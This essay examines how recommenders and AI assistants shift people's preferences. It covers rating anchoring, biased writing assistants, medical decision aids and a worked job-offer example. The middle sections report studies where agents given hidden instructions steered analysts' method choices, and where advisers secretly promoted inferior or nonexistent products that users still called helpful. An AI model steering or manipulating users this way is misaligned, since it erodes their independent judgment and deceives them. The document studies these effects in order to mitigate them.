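Many recommender systems show a predicted rating next to each item. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) asked users of the film site MovieLens to rate films again, and showed some of them predictions that were deliberately too high or too low. The new ratings moved towards the false predictions. Users also thought less of the system when its predictions were false, so they did sense that something was wrong.

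People re-rating an old film may just be unsure how much they liked it. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) showed people a made-up predicted rating for a television programme, then had them watch it and rate it straight afterwards. Those who saw a high prediction rated the programme higher. The effect depended on how reliable participants thought the system was, and in a further experiment ratings moved roughly in proportion to the error in the prediction.

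These participants might have copied the number without enjoying the programme more. The same team later tested this in *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018) and found that random star ratings changed how much people would pay for songs. Those participants could not simply have copied the ratings, because they were giving prices rather than stars.

A shopping assistant can also influence people through the features it asks about. Häubl and Murray (2003), in *Preference Construction and Persistence in Digital Marketplaces*, had people shop for tents with a program that asked how much they cared about certain features and ranked the tents accordingly. The features varied from shopper to shopper. People gave more weight to the features the program had asked about, and still did when they later chose tents without it. If the assistant asks the hiker about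 waterproofing but never mentions width, she may still give waterproofing more weight when she later shops for boots on her own.

Experience doesn't reliably protect people from this kind of influence. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered asking prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the altered prices swayed their valuations as much as undergraduates' valuations. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while most of the agents denied it.

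### Advice decided by a coin flip

A language model can give reasons as well as a rating. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much such reasons sway professionals. Anthropic's summary of the research, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions themselves.

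Fifty professional analysts studied data from a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. The cooperative's board wanted to extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, and otherwise to close it. Each analyst worked with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, and had to make four decisions about method, each between two defensible options, before recommending what the board should do. For example, the board had not defined productivity, so an analyst could reasonably measure the harvest per hectare or per dollar of operating cost.

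For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. In hidden instructions, the researchers told the agent to adopt that option as its own view, bring it up when the decision arose, and make the strongest case the data allowed. They also told it not to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and let it change its position if the evidence clearly went the other way. The analysts did not know about the coin flips. Because the favoured option was chosen at random, the researchers could attribute differences between the groups to the agent. Auditors could use the same method on other assistants.

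Analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, describes the options, and 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) reports the figure for each decision:

| Decision | Options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per dollar of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight farms | All equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
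| How to compare farms | By how each one changed after joining, or directly, with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Only those enrolled in the service, or all members | 81% |

Some analysts would have chosen the agent's option anyway, so the agent changed fewer than 86% of the choices. To measure its influence, Herdağdelen and colleagues also compared groups whose agents had opposite leans. If 86% of each group follow their agent, then 86% of analysts whose agent favours yield per hectare choose that measure, compared with 14% of those whose agent favours yield per dollar. The trial found this difference of 72 percentage points, with a plausible range from 60 to 83.

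In 77% of the decisions studied in KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent put forward its option before the analyst had taken a position. The researchers suspect that many analysts had no opinion at that point. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. These analysts were in much the same situation as the hiker, although they knew far more about statistics than she does about boots.

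In 38 cases, an analyst had already stated a preference. When the agent then argued for the other option, 60% of the analysts switched, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan before consulting the agent. The agent disagreed with two of the plan's choices and gave its reasons. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

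The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured closure. Herdağdelen and colleagues put the effect at 17 points, but with 50 people, a difference that large could have arisen by chance (p = 0.069). By then, the analysts had an estimate of the gain in productivity to compare with the board's threshold, so they had less left to decide.

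However, each decision about method could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the threshold. In an unplanned analysis, the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

An assistant could influence the man with the job offer in the same indirect way, without ever telling him to take the job. It could argue for comparing salaries before rent, counting only the friends he sees every week, and judging the new city by what it will be like in five years. Each suggestion is defensible, but once he has accepted all three, he may feel that the answer is obvious.

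### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, the analysts explained in a questionnaire why they had chosen each option over the alternative. They couldn't look back at their conversations with the agent. 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all, and 52% considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on all four decisions were about as confident as those who had resisted at least once (71 and 73 out of 100).

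These answers resemble those in the choice blindness experiments, where people defended photographs they had not picked, but the analysts had made these choices themselves and remembered most of them correctly. They may also have been aware of the agent's influence even though they didn't mention it. Someone asked why she measured yield per hectare will usually give a reason for using that measure, and may not think to add who suggested it. Herdağdelen and colleagues accept that some analysts may have gone along with the agent to finish sooner, without being persuaded. In either case, a reader could not tell from the explanations how much the agent had contributed.

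The trial has other weaknesses. The researchers registered their analysis plan before most of the analysts began, but after the first 17 had started. The trial used only one task and synthetic data, and nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years' experience of such work. All of the analysts were new to farming, and a specialist might have had firmer views. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that the effect did not reliably vary with experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI, but a trial of only 50 people could have missed a moderate difference.

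The most important limitation is that the researchers had instructed the agent to advocate one side. Ordinary assistants may argue less persistently, but they still favor some options. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If thousands of analysts use that agent, they could separately reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for evidence.

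### What working without the agent cost

Eleven other analysts did the task without AI, and six of them made serious errors of method or coding, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with the agent. The gap in errors is too large to attribute to chance, but 新智元 reports that the 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may already have differed from the others.

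A smaller study suggests that relying on an agent can also let errors through. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals who used the same agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and checked the agent's output, but finished less. Such checking can catch a faulty calculation, but it would not have caught the leans in the farming trial, because "yield per hectare" contained no mistakes.

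Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that an agent make the best case for every option, or ask for the user's view before giving its own. They also want agents to point out when the user is making a judgment call. They want organisations to decide which judgments need a person's independent opinion and to set aside time for it. The agent in their trial rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

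Asking for the user's view first probably helps those who have one. When the agent opposed a stated view, 40% of analysts kept it, while only 14% of all choices went against the agent. But analysts who spoke up early may have had stronger opinions, so we can't tell how much speaking first helped. Asking first could backfire with the hiker, who would have to improvise a view on lugs, so making the case for both kinds seems better for her.

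### Suggested sentences and slanted explanations

A writing assistant can influence people without appearing to advise them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant, built on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences and that the researchers had set to favour one side. People who used it were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a survey afterwards also shifted towards it.

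GPT-3 is very weak by current standards, but later experiments found a similar effect. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The assistant's suggestions changed people's views more than reading similar arguments did, so the information in the suggestions can't account for the whole effect. One possible reason is that people who accept a suggested sentence have made the argument in their own essay. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not remove the effect.

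Small changes in how a shop describes a product can also affect what people buy. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, asked 529 people to choose an instant coffee or a hotel. Participants first said which features they wanted and ranked them by importance. The program then showed them four products that suited those preferences, two of which had an environmental advantage, such as recyclable packaging. A language model wrote an explanation for each product.

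The first group saw explanations that did not mention the environment. The second read a plain statement of the greener products' environmental advantage, and the third read the same fact in more favourable wording. The fourth read that most people choose greener products. The last three groups also saw a badge on the greener products.

Plainly stating the advantage improved people's opinion of the explanations but left their choices essentially unchanged, so how much people like an explanation is a poor guide to how much it influences them. By contrast, 69% of people chose a greener product after reading the favourable wording, and 67% did so after reading about other customers. People in these two groups found it easier to decide and were just as satisfied with their choices.

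This experiment was a fairly demanding test because people had a chance to state their preferences before they saw any recommendations. All four products already suited them, so the wording could determine which one they chose. The hiker has decided far less. If three boots meet her requirements and the assistant adds that most walkers choose the second, that remark may determine her choice, even if it is true.

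### Advisers with something to sell

The agents in the farming trial had no reason to prefer either option, and both were reasonable. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which the advisers promoted worse options. The researchers gave 233 people everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to respond to criticism at work. Each decision had one option that best fitted the scenario and three inferior ones. The inferior products included one that did not exist and one that tied the buyer to a subscription.

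Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI adviser. One adviser was neutral, another had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option, and a third had the same instruction and a set of established persuasion tactics. The two advisers with hidden instructions raised the odds that people would prefer an inferior option roughly five- to eightfold. Preferences moved by up to 38 percentage points in decisions about money and up to 20 in emotional ones.

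Most people still liked the advice. In the money decisions, 86.8% and 78.9% called the two misleading advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. A company that judged its shopping assistant by customer ratings would see only a modest drop in those ratings if the assistant misled people.

These decisions were imaginary, and people may guard their own money more carefully. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) uses a more realistic task, in which people pick an e-book and then receive it. It also separates placement from persuasion, either of which a sponsor might pay for. In one version of its chat, sponsored books come first but keep their ordinary descriptions. In another, the model also tries to persuade people to choose them.

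The hiker needs different defences against sponsored claims and sponsored placement. If the assistant claims that a sponsored boot grips mud better than its rivals, she can ask for evidence or look up a review. If it describes all the boots fairly but lists the sponsored one first, she has no claim to check and would have to know that someone had paid for the position.

### When earlier choices decide what comes next

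An assistant that serves the same person for months can base each recommendation on how she responded to earlier ones, and a small accident at the start can then grow. Suppose the hiker, who now owns boots, asks every Friday for a weekend walk. She likes forests and the coast equally and goes wherever the assistant suggests. After f forest walks and c coastal walks, it recommends a forest with probability

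P(forest) = (f + 1) / (f + c + 2)

The first recommendation is equally likely to be a forest or the coast. After one forest, the probability of another is 67%, and after two it is 75%. The chance that her first three walks are all of the same kind is 50%, twice what it would be if the assistant tossed a coin each week. Over many years, there is an even chance that one kind will make up more than three-quarters of her walks.

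The hiker's record would then suggest a strong preference for, say, forests, although she never had one. She may also develop one, because she has learned the forest paths but not how to read a tide table. An assistant could limit the effect by sometimes ignoring the record. If it tossed a coin for one walk in five, the shares would move back towards half and half, though very slowly.

When a system changes what its users want, researchers call the change an induced preference shift, and some have proposed penalising such shifts in training. Recommender systems do change what people consume. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment on Spotify in which some users saw podcasts matched to their taste in music and others saw podcasts popular with people of their age and sex. The personalised group streamed 29% more podcasts, but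 the variety each person listened to was about 12% lower. Their listening also changed in parts of the app outside the experiment, which could mean that their tastes had begun to change or only that they went looking for shows they had already started.

Field experiments on political opinions have mostly found small shifts or none. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, showed Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order instead of the usual selection. Over three months around the 2020 American election, those users spent much less time on the sites, but their political attitudes did not change measurably. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested nearly 9,000 people on a video site that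 imitated YouTube and found limited effects on polarization.

A more targeted change did have an effect. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) showed 1,256 X users either more or fewer posts hostile to the other party for ten days. The users' feelings towards that party changed by about two points on a 100-point scale.

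These results are reassuring about people who already have settled views, as many adults do about political parties, but less so about the hiker, who has no views on boots for a recommendation to overcome. They also concern feeds of other people's posts, whereas an assistant that talks to one person about one decision can answer each of his objections, as the agent did in the farming trial. I know of no field experiment that has followed people through months of such advice and measured their tastes before and after.

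### What engagement measures

Companies usually judge recommendations by engagement, meaning how much people click, watch or come back. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that engagement is a poor guide to what people want on reflection, even for a company that wants to please them. In the paper's model, part of a person acts on impulse and another part considers whether the time is well spent. The company sees only the resulting behaviour.

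Suppose, for example, that a man opens a video app to learn how to fix a tap. The first video is worth four units to him and the rest are worth nothing, but each one takes one unit of his time. After every video, he gives in to the impulse to watch another with probability p, so he watches an average of 1 / (1 − p) videos.

| Chance he watches another | Average videos watched | Value after subtracting time |
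|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 67% | 3 | 1 |
| 75% | 4 | 0 |
| 80% | 5 | −1 |

As the app gets better at tempting him, he watches more and gains less. At four videos, engagement has doubled and the app has become worthless to him. At five, he would be better off without it, and if he realises this, he will delete it. The company would see engagement rise steadily until he suddenly left, a pattern that Kleinberg and colleagues' model also produces. But if the company added a second useful video, he might also watch more, and be glad of it. The company could not tell from the viewing figures alone which kind of change it had made.

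*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence of this gap. The study surveyed Twitter users about posts that the site's engagement-based algorithm had selected for them. Users did not prefer the algorithm's selection of political posts to those in a chronological feed.

A developer could try to measure considered preferences instead, for example by asking users a week later whether a recommendation had been worth following. That would help more with the man and his tap, since he knew what he wanted, than with the man who has the job offer, who may come to approve of whichever choice he makes.

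### Profiles that outlast a taste

Many assistants now keep notes about their users and consult those notes in later conversations. Suppose the hiker asks for light boots in March because her knee is sore, and the assistant records that she prefers light boots. By October, her knee has healed and she is planning a wet mountain walk, but the assistant recommends light boots again.

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can tell when an old preference applies. In one example, a researcher wants a paper to emphasise classical methods when she writes with Dr. Chen, who has objected to newer ones, and computational methods when she writes with Dr. Park, who recommends them. The benchmark contains 756 histories, each with eight earlier conversations and a new request, and the model has to work out what the user wants now. In a third of the histories, the user's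 preference in the same situation has reversed since an earlier conversation.

Kim and colleagues broke each preference into separate expectations and scored the models on precision and recall. Precision is the share of the expectations a model listed that the user had, and recall is the share of the user's expectations that the model found. If a user has three expectations and the model lists four, two of them right, its precision is 50% and its recall is 67%. None of the ten models exceeded 50% precision or 65% recall, so at least half of the expectations they attributed to users were typically wrong or irrelevant.

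The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which developers have since replaced, and newer ones may do much better. But CUPID is easier than real life in some respects. Its users are simulated, their preferences are written in advance, and every request names the person or thing that the preference depends on. In real life, the hiker may not mention that her knee has healed, because she doesn't know the assistant recorded that it was sore.

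A better note would include the circumstances, such as "wanted light boots in March because of a sore knee". As with defaults, it should also distinguish what she asked for from what she merely accepted.

Stored notes could do more harm to the man with the job offer. Suppose that one evening, after a conversation largely about his mother, he writes that he will probably stay. The assistant records that he wants to live near his family. Two days later he asks for help comparing the two salaries, and the assistant begins by reminding him how much his family matters to him. He may take this as his settled view, even though it was only how he felt that evening.

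## Laying out the decision so the user can weigh it

An assistant can help the man with the job offer without telling him what to do. It can set out his options and help him work out how much each difference between them matters to him. Medical researchers have tested this kind of help more than anyone else, because patients often face serious choices they have never thought about before.

### Decisions that depend on the patient

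Someone who tears the anterior cruciate ligament, which steadies the knee, can either have surgery to replace it or build up the surrounding muscles with physiotherapy. For most people, the two treatments work about equally well. Doctors call a decision like this preference-sensitive, because the evidence favours neither option and the choice depends on what the patient wants. The same injury usually isn't preference-sensitive for professional athletes, who tend to need surgery (Meinhardt, Eggeling and colleagues, 2020, *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making*).

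By this test, the man's decision about the job is preference-sensitive, but the hiker's choice of lugs isn't once she knows she will be walking through mud.

A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that prepares someone for a health decision. At a minimum, it states the decision, gives the evidence on each option's benefits and harms, and helps the person work out which of those matter most to them. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* includes leaving things as they are among the options. A man considering a screening test for prostate cancer might read how many men in a thousand avoid dying of the disease because of the test, and how many are treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. He might then rate how much he cares about each outcome.

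An assistant can easily list the man's options, but it will have trouble estimating how likely each outcome is. Nobody has run a trial showing how many people in a hundred make close friends within a year of moving to this city. The assistant should tell him that it doesn't know, because an invented percentage would look as reliable as the salary figure.

### What decision aids achieve

*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) combined 209 randomised trials covering 71 different decisions and 107,698 participants. The trials compared decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

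| Outcome | Effect of a decision aid | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 |
| Informed choice that fits the person's values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 |
| Feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower out of 100 | 58 |
| Feeling unclear about one's values | 7.9 points lower out of 100 | 55 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 28% less likely | 21 |
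| Regret | No clear difference | 22 |

Feeling uninformed and feeling unclear are parts of decisional conflict, a questionnaire measure of how unsure someone is about a choice. Decision aids lengthened consultations by an average of only 1.5 minutes when doctors and patients used them together, and made no clear difference to consultation length when patients used them beforehand.

There is strong evidence that people learn more with decision aids, but weaker evidence that they choose in line with their values, partly because few trials measured this. Researchers also judge each choice against what the patient said was important, and the patient may have improvised that answer. Regret depends less on that answer, and decision aids didn't reduce it.

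Decision aids may help undecided people most. *Effectiveness of decision aids for female BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutation carriers* reviews trials in women with an inherited high risk of breast and ovarian cancer. In a 2009 trial by Schwartz and colleagues, a decision aid reduced decisional conflict among women who were undecided at the start, but had no clear effect on those who had already decided. A 2017 trial in the same review found no effect on decisional conflict after three, six or twelve months, so the benefit isn't dependable.

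Even a good decision aid leaves many people unprepared to decide. *A targeted decision aid for the elderly* counted people as prepared to decide about bowel cancer screening if they answered at least 10 of 15 factual questions correctly and felt clear about their values. The share who met both criteria rose from 4% to 41% after they used the aid, which is a large improvement, though the trial had no control group.

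### Exercises for working out what matters

Values clarification means sorting out what matters to a person in a particular decision. Some decision aids only describe the options. Others also include an exercise, such as listing pros and cons, ranking features, or saying how many years of life one would give up to avoid a side effect. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed trials of 43 such exercises. On average, the exercises cut the share of people whose choices conflicted with their stated values by four percentage points and reduced decisional conflict by 0.20 standard deviations.

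Multicriteria decision analysis gave the best results. The user rates how much each feature matters, and a program calculates how well each option fits those ratings. The calculation is the same weighted total that ranked the hiker's three boots, except that the user supplies the weights.

Several experiments from 2020 tested different exercises on the same imaginary choice between two operations for colon cancer. Listing pros and cons or rating each feature made people feel less conflicted but didn't bring their choices closer to their stated values. Dividing a fixed number of points among the features or calculating which operation fitted best made people feel less conflicted and also brought their choices closer to their values.

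Witteman and colleagues warn that the advantage of calculating the fit may be partly circular. If researchers judge a program by how many people choose the operation that matches their ratings, the program can score well simply by telling people which operation that is. Witteman and colleagues' main findings also rest mostly on hypothetical decisions.

*Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) tested an exercise in which people rate combinations of features, with each new combination based on their earlier answers. People's choices moved closer to their values, but they felt no clearer about those values and no less conflicted. If an assistant asks the man whether such an exercise helped, his answer may therefore be misleading.

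The choice of exercise can also change what people say matters. In a 2013 trial, about 600 men considered whether to be screened for prostate cancer. Choosing between imaginary screening tests made men slightly less likely to name the risk of dying as the most important feature, while rating and ranking the features made that risk more important to them. Neither exercise changed how many intended to be screened. This looks like a milder version of the clash between choosing and pricing, so the man might give his mother more weight in one exercise than in another.

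By default, an assistant will usually just talk to the user about what matters, and trials of open discussion have had weak results. Among 99 people with advanced cancer, discussion improved communication with their doctors but increased distress and didn't reduce decisional conflict. In a more encouraging trial of 894 women with heavy periods, information alone didn't affect which treatments they had, but fewer had the more invasive treatment when they also discussed what mattered to them. These conversations were with people, so a language model might do better or worse.

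### Three kinds of talk

Many doctors try to combine information and values through shared decision making, where the doctor and patient decide together. *Shared Decision Making* (Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues, 2012) describes this as helping a patient move from initial preferences to informed ones. It warns that patients who are suddenly given all the responsibility may feel abandoned.

Elwyn, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *A three-talk model for shared decision making*, revised the original steps:

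1. **Team talk.** The doctor explains that there is a choice to make, offers support, and asks about the patient's goals.
2. **Option talk.** They compare the options, including the chances of benefit and harm.
3. **Decision talk.** The doctor asks what matters most to the patient, and they work towards a decision that reflects it.

The steps can overlap or repeat, and patients may need time between them to talk to family. Elwyn and colleagues developed the model by consulting researchers and doctors, so their paper shows that people find it reasonable but doesn't show that it improves decisions. Of the 316 doctors they surveyed, 59% thought it could help in practice.

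Experts tend to spend most of their time on the options. *How shared is decision‐making in multidisciplinary tumour conferences with patient participation?* analysed meetings where several specialists discussed a patient's cancer with the patient present. Option talk made up 78% of what people said, decision talk 17%, and team talk 5%. An assistant that gives the man a long comparison of two cities makes the same mistake, since he already knows most of it.

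### When the doctor recommends one option

A careful layout of the options can lose much of its value if a doctor then adds a recommendation. In *The Role of Physicians' Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions*, Gurmankin, Baron and colleagues (2002) gave 102 volunteers imaginary cases in which one treatment was obviously better for the patient's health. The doctor recommended that treatment, advised against it, or made no recommendation. When the doctor advised against the better treatment, volunteers moved away from the choice they made without a recommendation.

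Hospital patients responded similarly when they had already stated a preference. In one experiment, 102 people with schizophrenia and 101 with multiple sclerosis said which of two drugs they would prefer in an imaginary case. They then learned that a doctor recommended the other one. About 48% of the patients with schizophrenia and 26% of those with multiple sclerosis switched, and those who switched were less satisfied with their decision than those who didn't.

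Meinhardt and colleagues had 201 people, nearly all of them students, imagine tearing a knee ligament. Participants read about surgery and physiotherapy, gave their preference, and then watched a video in which a doctor explained both treatments and recommended one. Their preferences moved towards the recommended treatment, and their opinion of it improved. The change of opinion suggests that people weren't only deferring to the doctor.

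*Physician Recommendations Trump Patient Preferences in Prostate Cancer Treatment Decisions* (Scherr, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2017) found that, in real decisions, the doctor's recommendation influenced treatment more than the patient's preference did. The recommendations depended mainly on the patient's age and what his tumour looked like under the microscope. MDedge reported that Peter Ubel, a doctor who studies medical decisions, told an audience that patients' earlier leanings "had no influence on what treatment they got".

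These real cases are harder to interpret than the experiments, because the medical facts that lead a doctor to recommend treatment may also persuade the patient. Urology Times' *Study shows physician recommendations drive prostate cancer treatment decisions* describes a later study with a similar result, in which patients were highly satisfied and felt little conflict. Their doctors may have taken their preferences into account, or the patients may have come to like what they had chosen.

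Doctors can't solve the problem by withholding recommendations. Most patients interviewed for *Patient and physician views of shared decision making in cancer* wanted a recommendation and wanted to know what their doctors would choose for themselves or their families, but most doctors were reluctant or ambivalent. Earlier research reviewed by Meinhardt and colleagues suggests that patients can be less satisfied and less certain without a recommendation.

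"What would you do?" and "What do you recommend?" may also get different answers. In an experiment with an imaginary case of bird flu, 62.9% of doctors who were deciding for themselves chose the option with the higher death rate, but only 48.5% of those advising a patient recommended it. An assistant can't honestly say what it would do, since it can't be in the man's position. It can still tell him which option seems to fit what he has said, and why.

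The man can check the assistant's reasons against his own if it helps him weigh his options before recommending one. If it recommends first, he may fill in the exercise to match the recommendation, much as the analysts in Anthropic's farming trial repeated their agent's arguments as reasons for their choices.

### How many options to show

In 2000, the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published an experiment with a jam-tasting stall in a Californian grocery shop. When the stall had 24 jams, 60% of passing customers stopped, compared with 40% when it had six. But only 3% of those who stopped bought a jar when there were 24 jams, compared with 30% when there were six. Psychologists call this choice overload, meaning that extra options make people less likely to choose or less happy with what they choose.

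Later experiments often failed to find choice overload. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 50 experiments in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* and found an average effect of almost exactly zero. But the results varied widely, and extra options did harm in some experiments and good in others.

*Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) found that overload depends on how complex the options are, how difficult the task is, what the person is trying to do, and how uncertain the person's preferences are. Someone who already knows she wants strawberry jam can look for it among 24 jars as easily as among six, but someone who doesn't know what she likes has to compare the jars.

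The hiker is therefore more likely than an experienced mountaineer to have trouble choosing from a list of thirty boots. None of this research establishes the correct number to show her, and much of it measures purchases rather than the quality of decisions. A customer who leaves without any jam may be no worse off. Still, it seems sensible to start with three or four boots that differ in useful ways, as long as she can ask for more.

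### An accurate shortlist that does harm

With a short list, each option has more influence on how the others look. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) uses an economic model to show that an assistant can rank the best product first on a shortlist and still leave some shoppers worse off.

In their model, a shop sells two products of different quality, and a third is available elsewhere. Without AI, shoppers compare the shop's two products. An AI assistant instead shows each shopper the two of the three products that would benefit her most. Sellers know this and adjust their prices. Shoppers know how much they value quality, but when they compare two products, they pay too much attention to whichever of price and quality differs more in percentage terms.

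If price stands out, a product worth V to the shopper at price p seems to offer her

δV − p

where δ is a number between ½ and 1 that sets how much weight quality keeps. Her real gain is V − p.

Suppose δ is ½. A shopper first sees boots A and C in a shop. Later, she asks an assistant, which shows her A and B. The prices of A and C have fallen because they now compete with B.

| Shown by | Boot | Worth to her | Price | Real gain | Gain as it seems to her |
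|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | A | $240 | $100 | $140 | $20 |
| Shop | C | $80 | $25 | $55 | $15 |
| Assistant | A | $240 | $95 | $145 | $25 |
| Assistant | B | $180 | $60 | $120 | $30 |

In the shop, she buys A and gains $140. With the assistant's shortlist, she buys B and gains $120, because she spends $40 less but gets a boot worth $60 less to her. The shortlist included A at a lower price than before, but A's extra cost looked larger beside B than it had beside C.

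In this kind of market, shoppers as a group still gain from the assistant, though some lose. If the AI picked the best boot for her to approve, she would get A. But sellers can respond by raising some prices, so delegating the choice doesn't protect everyone either.

This is a mathematical result, and nobody has yet shown how often it happens in real shops. It also assumes that the assistant knows exactly what each boot is worth to each shopper. The hiker doesn't know that herself, so the comparison may affect her even more. A developer testing whether a shortlist helps should look at what people choose from it, as well as whether the ranking is right. The assistant could also explain what the extra $35 for boot A would buy, since people tend to get that comparison wrong.

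### A reply to the man with the job offer

Suppose the man has told the assistant that the new job pays $15,000 a year more, that rent in the new city is $500 a month higher, and that he has lunch with his mother most Sundays. He sees his friends during the week. He asks whether he should go. The assistant might reply:

> This depends a lot on what matters to you. You could take the job, stay where you are, or ask the new employer whether you could work from home for part of the week, though I don't know whether they would agree.
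>
> | | Take the job | Stay | Work partly from home |
> |---|---|---|---|
> | Your mother | Eight hours of travel for a Sunday lunch | Most Sundays, as now | Most Sundays, with some long drives |
> | Friends | Occasional weekends, and new people to meet | Weekday evenings, as now | Some weekday evenings |
> | Money | About $9,000 a year more after the higher rent, before tax | No change | $15,000 a year more before tax, minus travel and somewhere to stay |
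> | Work | A new job, which you know more about than I do | Your present job | The new job, with less time in the office |
>
> I chose these rows from what you told me. Is there anything you'd add or cross out?
>
> Once the list looks right, you could share ten points among the rows according to how much each should count, then score each option out of ten on each row. I'll work out which option fits best and how easily the result would change. If you find yourself hoping for a different answer, I'd like to know that too.
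>
> I can also tell you which way I lean and why, but I'd suggest scoring the options first, because it's easy to be swayed by someone else's opinion.

In this reply, the assistant includes staying as a real option and gives very little space to facts he already has. It asks him to change the rows because, as Witteman and colleagues caution, exercises with a fixed list of features may leave out something else that matters to the person. It also offers a recommendation, so he doesn't have to press for one. The table is probably the weakest part, since it still favours whatever is easy to count.

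Suppose he gives three points each to his mother, money and work, and one to friends. To keep the sums short, he scores only two of the options:

| | Points | Take the job | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Friends | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Money | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Work | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| **Weighted total** | | **58** | **59** |

Staying wins by one point. If he moves one point of weight from his mother to his work, taking the job wins by 64 to 54. The arithmetic will nearly always produce a winner, even for someone who can't rank the two options. The assistant should therefore tell him that the result depends on how much weight he gives his mother relative to his work, and that he doesn't seem to have decided that yet.

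## Handing the decision back or waiting

An assistant can defer by handing the choice back to the user or by suggesting that they wait. Handing it back doesn't help a user deciding on a job offer if he still has no way to choose, and waiting helps only if he will know more next week.

### Why people put decisions off

People sometimes postpone a choice because they like several options and can't tell which they like best. In *Choice under Conflict*, Tversky and Shafir (1992) asked people whether they would rent a flat or wait. More people chose to wait when they were also offered a second flat with a different rent and distance from campus. If people simply picked whatever they valued most, adding an option would never make them more likely to wait.

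In *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, Dhar (1997) ran seven experiments in which students made imaginary decisions, mostly purchases. When Dhar offered one set of bookshelf speakers, 62% of students bought it. When he added a second set that was about equally attractive, only about half bought either set. When the second set was clearly worse, 69% bought one. Across four products, adding a comparable second option raised the share of students who bought nothing by 11 percentage points, and adding a worse one lowered it by 14.

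Dhar also kept the options the same and changed the task:

| Change to the task | Share who put off choosing |
|---|---|
| Students first rated every feature of both options | 17 points higher |
| Students first said how many dollars the better features were worth to them | 15 points lower |
| Students could take both options | 21 points lower |

Rating every feature made the two options seem more equally attractive. A long comparison table could therefore make a decision harder, even if everything in it is true. Putting dollar values on the features made choosing easier, but it made almost no difference when one option was clearly better. An assistant could ask the hiker to put dollar values on the features, though she may make up the figures on the spot.

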